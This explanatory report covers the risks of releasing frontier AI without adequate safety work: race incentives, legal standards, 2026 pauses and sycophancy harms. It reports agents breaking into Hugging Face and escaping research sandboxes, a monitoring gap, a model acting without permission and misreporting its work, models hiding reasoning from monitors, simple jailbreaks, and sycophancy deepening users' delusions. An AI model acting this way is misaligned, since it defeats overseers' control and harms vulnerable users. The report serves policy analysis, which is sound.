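# Societal Consequences of Releasing Highly Capable AI Systems Without Adequate Safety Work

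## What does it mean to release an AI system without adequate safety work?

An AI system is a trained program, called a model, that produces text, images, code or actions, together with the tools, instructions and safeguards that a developer puts around it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Releasing an AI system means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to a few chosen organisations, to the public through a website or app, or as files that anyone can download. Safety work is the testing, training, safeguards, security and monitoring that a developer uses to try to find and reduce harmful behaviour and misuse.

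When an AI system is released without adequate safety work, some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. Economists call this an externality. For example, if someone uses the system to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude image, she is harmed even if she has never used an AI product.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the widest survey of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Governments started the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it covers evidence only up to December 2025, so parts of it are already out of date.

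### How a model comes to behave as it does

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and other programmers can read them. Developers of frontier models instead build a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode patterns that nobody specified.

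Developers build an AI system in stages, starting with collecting and cleaning the data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Human raters score its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like those that scored highly. In mathematics and code, automatic checks can replace the raters. Finally, the developer combines the model with a chat window, web access, filters and other components to make a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

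A developer has the model's training code and all its weights but still cannot tell from them what the model will do. The model stores what it has learned across billions or trillions of weights, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, relies on major simplifying assumptions, and its results can be misleading.

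Knowing what a developer wants from training is also not enough to predict how a system will behave. The developer wants an accurate and helpful assistant, but pre-training rewards predicting the next word, and post-training rewards answers that raters like, with flattery as one known result. Models may also fail to apply the refusals they learned in post-training to unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have bypassed these refusals by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense or translating it into a language that was rare in the training data. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

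Developers learn a model's behaviour mainly by testing it, and any set of tests covers only some of the situations users will create. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a harsher assessment in September 2026. It warned that current training methods can lead agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser) to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they did, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel's main evidence was a July incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven months before the panel's warning, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues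 had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Bengio chairs that earlier report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are not independent, but the break-in itself makes the earlier judgement look less secure.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four stages are enough for most purposes, and they differ in how much the developer can still see and undo.

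A company first deploys a model internally, for testing and increasingly for research on the next model. At this stage, the company controls the machines, chooses the users and can switch the model off. Outsiders see very little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes how little outsiders know about the way companies decide on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose what such models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Some of that could go into the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU call for. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can do damage outside the company before any release.

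Next, the developer may give a few outsiders access. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. It released the model publicly on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). While access is limited, the developer knows who each user is and can withdraw the model without cutting off millions of customers.

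A public hosted service opens the model to anyone with an account, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can filter requests, keep records, ban users and push a correction to everybody at once. But the developer no longer knows much about who is asking or why, and many people will probe for weaknesses. One crowd-sourced project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks that made leading models break their own companies' rules. Some services also let customers train the model further for their own needs, which gives those customers part of the control over its behaviour.

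A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware, study it, adapt it to a neglected language or strip out its refusals. *Beyond Release* (2025) reports that developers who keep their models closed cite this loss of control, because they could not monitor a downloaded model and could do less to intervene or revoke access. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

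### What safety work consists of

Safety work begins before training and goes on after release. Its main kinds are easy to describe:

- Choosing the training data. A developer can leave out material on dangerous pathogens, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
- Training the model to refuse. Staff devise trick prompts that draw out harmful answers, then train the model to turn such prompts down.
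- Testing. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when pushed to do its best, for example at finding flaws in software. A propensity evaluation looks at what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail, perhaps by asking for bomb-making instructions in Morse code.
- Building safeguards around the model. A separate filter can read each request and answer, and block instructions for a weapon.
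- Limiting what an agent can touch. The developer can confine it to a sealed-off computer, known as a sandbox, with no route to the internet.
- Security. The company can restrict which employees are able to copy the weights.
- Monitoring. After release, staff can look for signs of fraud in the way people use the service, and close the accounts involved.

Developers usually report the tests, the known risks and the safeguards in a system card, a document that they publish with the model.

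None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Someone who splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, and asks for each in a separate conversation, may defeat both the model's training and a filter that reads one exchange at a time. Developers therefore layer their safeguards, an approach called defence-in-depth, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently, because a second layer adds no protection against a trick that defeats both. "Adequate" also cannot simply mean "as much safety work as possible", because safeguards have drawbacks. Filters use computing power, and a model that refuses more harmful questions also tends to refuse some legitimate ones, such as those from a student of biosecurity.

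### No agreed meaning of "adequate"

Every release carries some risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Developers currently make that decision, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate it before release. Outsiders can use three tests to judge it.

The most readily available test is the developer's own safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Under a typical clause, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger security, access controls and monitoring. Under Meta's framework, as it stood at the end of 2025, the company would not release a model that it rated "high" risk, and would stop developing one that it rated "critical". A company that breaks its own policy fails the easiest of the tests,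 but compliance is limited evidence of adequate safety work because the same company chose which risks to cover, set the thresholds and judged the result. There is still little outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for how well it describes its governance structure, because its framework laid out a sequence of planning, evaluating and deciding with too little detail on which bodies carry out these steps.

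The legal duty of care is a standard for adequate safety work that developers do not set themselves. In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone who owed a duty of care took less care than they should have and caused harm as a result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as professionals, owe this duty to their customers and perhaps to third parties. Some scholars express negligence as an inequality: conduct is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the benefit of going ahead. In the classic American version, B is the cost of the precaution that would have prevented the loss. As a hypothetical example of that version, if another month of testing would cost $20 million and remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss, the expected loss is $50 million, so skipping the month is negligent. Lawyers dispute the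 formula, but a more basic problem is that existing tests do not give a trustworthy value of P for a frontier model.

Matching competitors' practices does not by itself show that a developer's safety work was adequate. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on an old rule that tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, even if doing so was not customary. The paper would hold an AI developer to the standard of a prudent expert, and would require a developer that has safety logs and risk assessments to act on them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives custom somewhat more weight. Complying with an accepted industry standard could help show that a developer was not reckless, provided the standard itself survives scrutiny. The paper would let a developer blame a user for jailbreaking the model (defeating its safeguards with a trick) only if the trick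 was sophisticated, so that developers could not benefit from building weak safeguards. For agents, *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more concrete rule, under which a court would ask whether the developer had built in specific, identifiable features, such as gates that verify constraints.

Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and because the developer, the maker of an application, the company that deploys it and the user share responsibility. Courts also usually rule after the damage has happened.

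Other hazardous industries offer the strictest standard for adequate safety work. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, regulators and operators work with explicit numerical limits on risk. AI safety frameworks typically contain no such limits, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. No frontier release to date could meet this standard if it were applied literally. Developers can reasonably reply that an aircraft has a narrow job and well-studied ways of failing, whereas people put a general-purpose model to uses that nobody listed in advance. This explains why AI frameworks lack numerical limits, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is small.

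The same release might therefore satisfy the developer's framework, leave a court undecided, and fall far short of aviation practice. Calling safety work inadequate conveys little unless the writer also names the standard it failed to meet.

### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use a person sets out to do harm and the system helps. The quantity that matters is uplift, or how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. In a malfunction the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy, and can arise even when each system works as intended. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose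 models.)

Better safety work can prevent much malicious use. An image generator trained on pictures of nudity can produce fake intimate images of real people. If the developer removes those pictures from the training data, the generator loses much of this ability before anyone can abuse it. Safety work can also prevent harm from many malfunctions. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction and tries to delete a customer's files will fail if the developer has confined it to a sandbox with no access to them.

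A writing assistant that makes no errors and refuses every harmful request may still lead employers to hire fewer junior writers. Filters and red teams would not prevent this, because the assistant has no fault to find. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, including writing, though no effect on overall employment. They add that layered safeguards may do less for systemic risks than for accidents and misuse. Safety work can still reduce some systemic risks. When hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, a single flaw can affect all of them, and a developer can prevent this by finding the flaw before release.

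### Documented, alleged, modelled and forecast harm

The evidence for these harms varies in strength, so this report uses four terms to distinguish them. A documented harm is one that an investigation, a measurement or the responsible company's admission has shown to have happened, such as the use of AI to make fake intimate images. An alleged harm is one that a claimant, journalist or official asserts but no court or independent inquiry has confirmed, such as an untested claim in a lawsuit. A modelled harm comes from an experiment, simulation or calculation that stands in for the real event, as when researchers show in a laboratory that a model can underperform in a safety test. A forecast is a judgement about the future, such as an economist's estimate of how many jobs automation will remove by 2030.

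Each grade applies to a single claim rather than a whole subject. For example, individual cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

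## Why would a developer release a system it does not understand?

A developer that spends three more months on testing pays the extra wages, delays its sales and may lose customers to a rival. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, who will never know that they escaped harm. A company can therefore have a reason to release a system early even when its own researchers would rather wait, and that reason gets stronger when a competitor is close behind.

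*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written nine years before ChatGPT, uses a small mathematical model to study this incentive. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, with a single winner. Its percentages illustrate how the pressure works and are not forecasts.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the AI first. Each team chooses how careful to be, and caution slows it down. The race model has five quantities:

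- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' skills differ so widely that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.
- s is the level of precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

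Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with precautions at s = 0.9. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one team cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Since a win is worth 0.9, this adds about 0.009 to its expected payoff. The team also runs an extra 0.01 of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005, so it still gains overall. Its rival makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss,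 at s = 0.5.

At that point neither team can do better by changing only its own precautions, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, although neither team wanted one at any stage. Each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With five teams in the example, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each of the five would win only a fifth of the time, so it has little to lose by taking extra risk, but it gains as much as before by overtaking the others.

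Knowledge makes the race more dangerous for a different reason. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, it sets its precautions at half that number: a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses s = 0.2, because it knows it is weak and must gamble. If both teams know everything, the leader has to watch the runner-up. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the runner-up could abandon all precautions and score 0.6, so the leader can afford an s of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster in that race is 90%. A leader with a long lead can be careful, but the average lead is only a third. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

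| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and lower enmity reduces it in every column. Adding teams usually raises the risk. However, if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers it, because only weak teams take chances with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

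Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. Real teams have imprecise information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and react step by step instead of going straight to the equilibrium. Other omissions matter more for commercial releases. Companies have no single finishing line, since they release a new system every few months and can learn from a bad one. Precautions may also improve the product. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world, and another comment proposed adding a government regulator.

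The United States now has something like that regulator. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies. The race model also leaves out courts, so its teams never pay damages. These objections don't change the direction of the effects. Close contests and hostile rivals still lead people to take fewer precautions, even when they fear a disaster.

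### Evidence that competition has shortened safety work

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true of standard tests, which a computer can run overnight, but it is less convincing for red-teaming, where an expert needs time to find a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

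Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. The company called the first version experimental and said it had tested the model before releasing it. If so, Google reported its tests late, which is a lesser fault than skipping them, but nobody outside the company could check its claim during those three weeks.

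The clearest link to competition is in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the race model's full-information case, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made pausing conditional on what competitors do.

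The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted that evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew, against a fixed standard rather than against each other. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0.

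| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

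The reviewers graded companies most harshly on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, and six companies failed.

These grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute could not verify the companies' claims, so it assumed that official reports were truthful. It also sent companies a survey to fill the gaps, and five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Two of the indicators have little to do with how safe a product is, so a company could test carefully and still lose marks on both. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

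The index is good evidence that leading companies fall short of what a group of well-informed critics wants. It has no indicator for testing time, and a low grade could result from competition, indifference or a small budget. The companies with the lowest scores, Mistral and DeepSeek, are not the ones closest to leading the race.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly slowed down in ways a team in the race model would avoid. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and a finding on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

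OpenAI also set up closer monitoring of models that use tools during training and testing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble, and staff are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives an estimate that the monitoring adds 20% to the cost of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. A rival that skipped the monitoring would keep that money or spend it on more training.

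In September OpenAI began a second pause, stopping training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and got answers from an outside chatbot. The company set teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI patched the weaknesses and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and told the public on 23 October. Outside checking was partial. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that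 OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The news broke on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. It did worse on both counts in tests than the model it was meant to replace, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). Jain added that OpenAI wants its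 models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships (CNBC, cited in Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

These decisions are evidence against the view that competition always wins, but circumstances made them easier. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, so commercial and safety interests favoured the same choice. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Florida had sued the company and was asking a court to bar it from developing new models without additional safeguards, and the Australian government had just learned that OpenAI's models had entered four of its websites without authorisation.

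Google's restraint is harder to interpret. It announced its own frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September with restricted initial access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). A company may restrict access for safety or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

OpenAI continued to release other models. On 26 October it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests for deception of users. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price and with a higher overall score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

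On 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and through its API. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized professional work and cost. OpenAI cut its prices per unit of text by 20% and claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep office work, at 5% of the cost. Mynavi News reported that Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5.2 first with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

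OpenAI had more at stake financially than sales of Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the launch came days before Anthropic's first day on the stock market. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the next year.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was its misleading reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore appears to have accepted some of this fault instead of removing it, although it also described the safeguards around the newer model as its strongest yet.

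The timing fits the race model, since OpenAI returned to the market with a partly fixed product after two rivals had overtaken it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the company needed seven weeks to train and test a better model and released it when it was ready. No public evidence shows which consideration decided the date. Either way, OpenAI held back only briefly. It paused training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, and the upgrade it had planned for October reached users in mid-November.

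### Employees who think unreleased models unsafe

A week after the launch, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

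According to the sources, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, also teaches the model to cheat to get the reward, and more capable models are better at cheating. Companies have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said that the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

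These dangers are alleged. Mills's sources are unnamed, so readers cannot judge what they had seen or how many colleagues agree with them, and two dozen people are a small part of two companies with thousands of staff. But employees have good reasons to stay anonymous, and part of the account has support on the record. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

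Neither company denied the central claim in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security. This assurance is weaker than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February because it leaves the decision entirely to the company.

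The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This matters for one remedy Mills describes, which is that some people want companies to keep their most capable models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or office work. This would keep the models away from malicious users, but it would not end the race, because a company could still use a stronger internal model to build better products and the next model. Outsiders would also see even less of the safety work than they do now.

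### Proposals for common limits

If each company cuts precautions because its rivals might, an obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the time of the August pause that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries", as Fortune reported. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Pachocki later published a proposal for industry-wide limits on development, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

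Armstrong and colleagues had suggested agreements of this kind in 2013, along with merging teams and building trust to reduce enmity. In their two-team example, both teams would gain from an agreement to maintain complete safety, but each would gain more by secretly breaking it, so each needs a way to check the other. Evaluators inside the companies could do this checking, but they would have to be careful about what they passed on, because rivals in the race model take greater risks when they learn each other's capabilities.

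The Future of Life Institute had criticised earlier statements in which Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind supported the option of a pause. Each would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause or who would judge. The companies can reasonably answer part of this criticism by pointing out that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every company can always make this argument, and if all of them act on it, none will stop.

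Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, or frightening officials into rules that would suit it and burden smaller competitors. Amodei rejected the charge. Sacks made it a year before the proposals to pace development, but the same suspicion applies to them. A common limit on progress would protect whoever is ahead when it begins, and companies that warn their products are dangerously powerful also advertise them, especially when they are selling shares or raising money.

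A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it, and the anonymous employees who told Axios much the same thing had no obvious commercial reason to do so. The charge of self-interest is stronger against proposals that require nothing of a company until its rivals agree than against OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic and Google could keep selling.

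## What happens when a chatbot's effect on its users was not tested?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had found a fault, but in April 2025 it had released an update to GPT-4o with a fault that none of its tests measured. The update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, even when they were angry, impulsive or unwell. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described its mistake in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

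### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a chat model's answers with several reward signals. One might measure accuracy, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further towards agreement. In its first explanation, posted in April and reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

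Before launch, the update did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, but also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

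OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease. It relied on the scores and went ahead with the launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

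The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for them.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

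The previous version was still GPT-4o, which critics also considered too agreeable. It stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Most of the lawsuits concern this model.

### How agreement can worsen a crisis

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Friends and relatives often challenge such a belief while it is still only an odd idea. A chatbot that agrees makes the idea look better supported, and people tend to enjoy the agreement. In live conversations reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users of a sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on the study's scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair a conflict and half a point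 more likely to return to the AI.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could mislead even an ideal Bayesian, a person who revises each belief by exactly as much as the evidence seems to warrant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman thinks her theory has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to support a true theory as a false one, so each supportive answer doubles the odds. After seven such answers, the odds are 128 to 9, and she is 93% sure. But if the chatbot supports whatever its users suggest, its answers gave her no information and she should still be at 10%. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts would not fully protect her, because it could still present only the true facts that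 favour her theory.

Long conversations increase the danger. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so hundreds of messages about a conspiracy can lead it to continue in the same vein. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long exchanges, and that its filters have sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. A chatbot may therefore give a suicidal user a helpline number at first but a harmful reply several hours later.

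When a chatbot's memory carries details from one conversation into the next, a new chat may not give the user a fresh start. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A lack of memory can also be dangerous. If someone reveals a suicidal plan in one chat and then opens another, a model without memory may treat the next question as innocent. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time.

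### Evidence from chat logs and medical records

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined these conversations most closely, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label every message using 28 categories. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human annotators 78% of the time.

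The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (another passage of the paper says more than 80%). They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This correlation doesn't establish that the romantic messages prolonged the conversations, because a person who was already infatuated would also keep talking.

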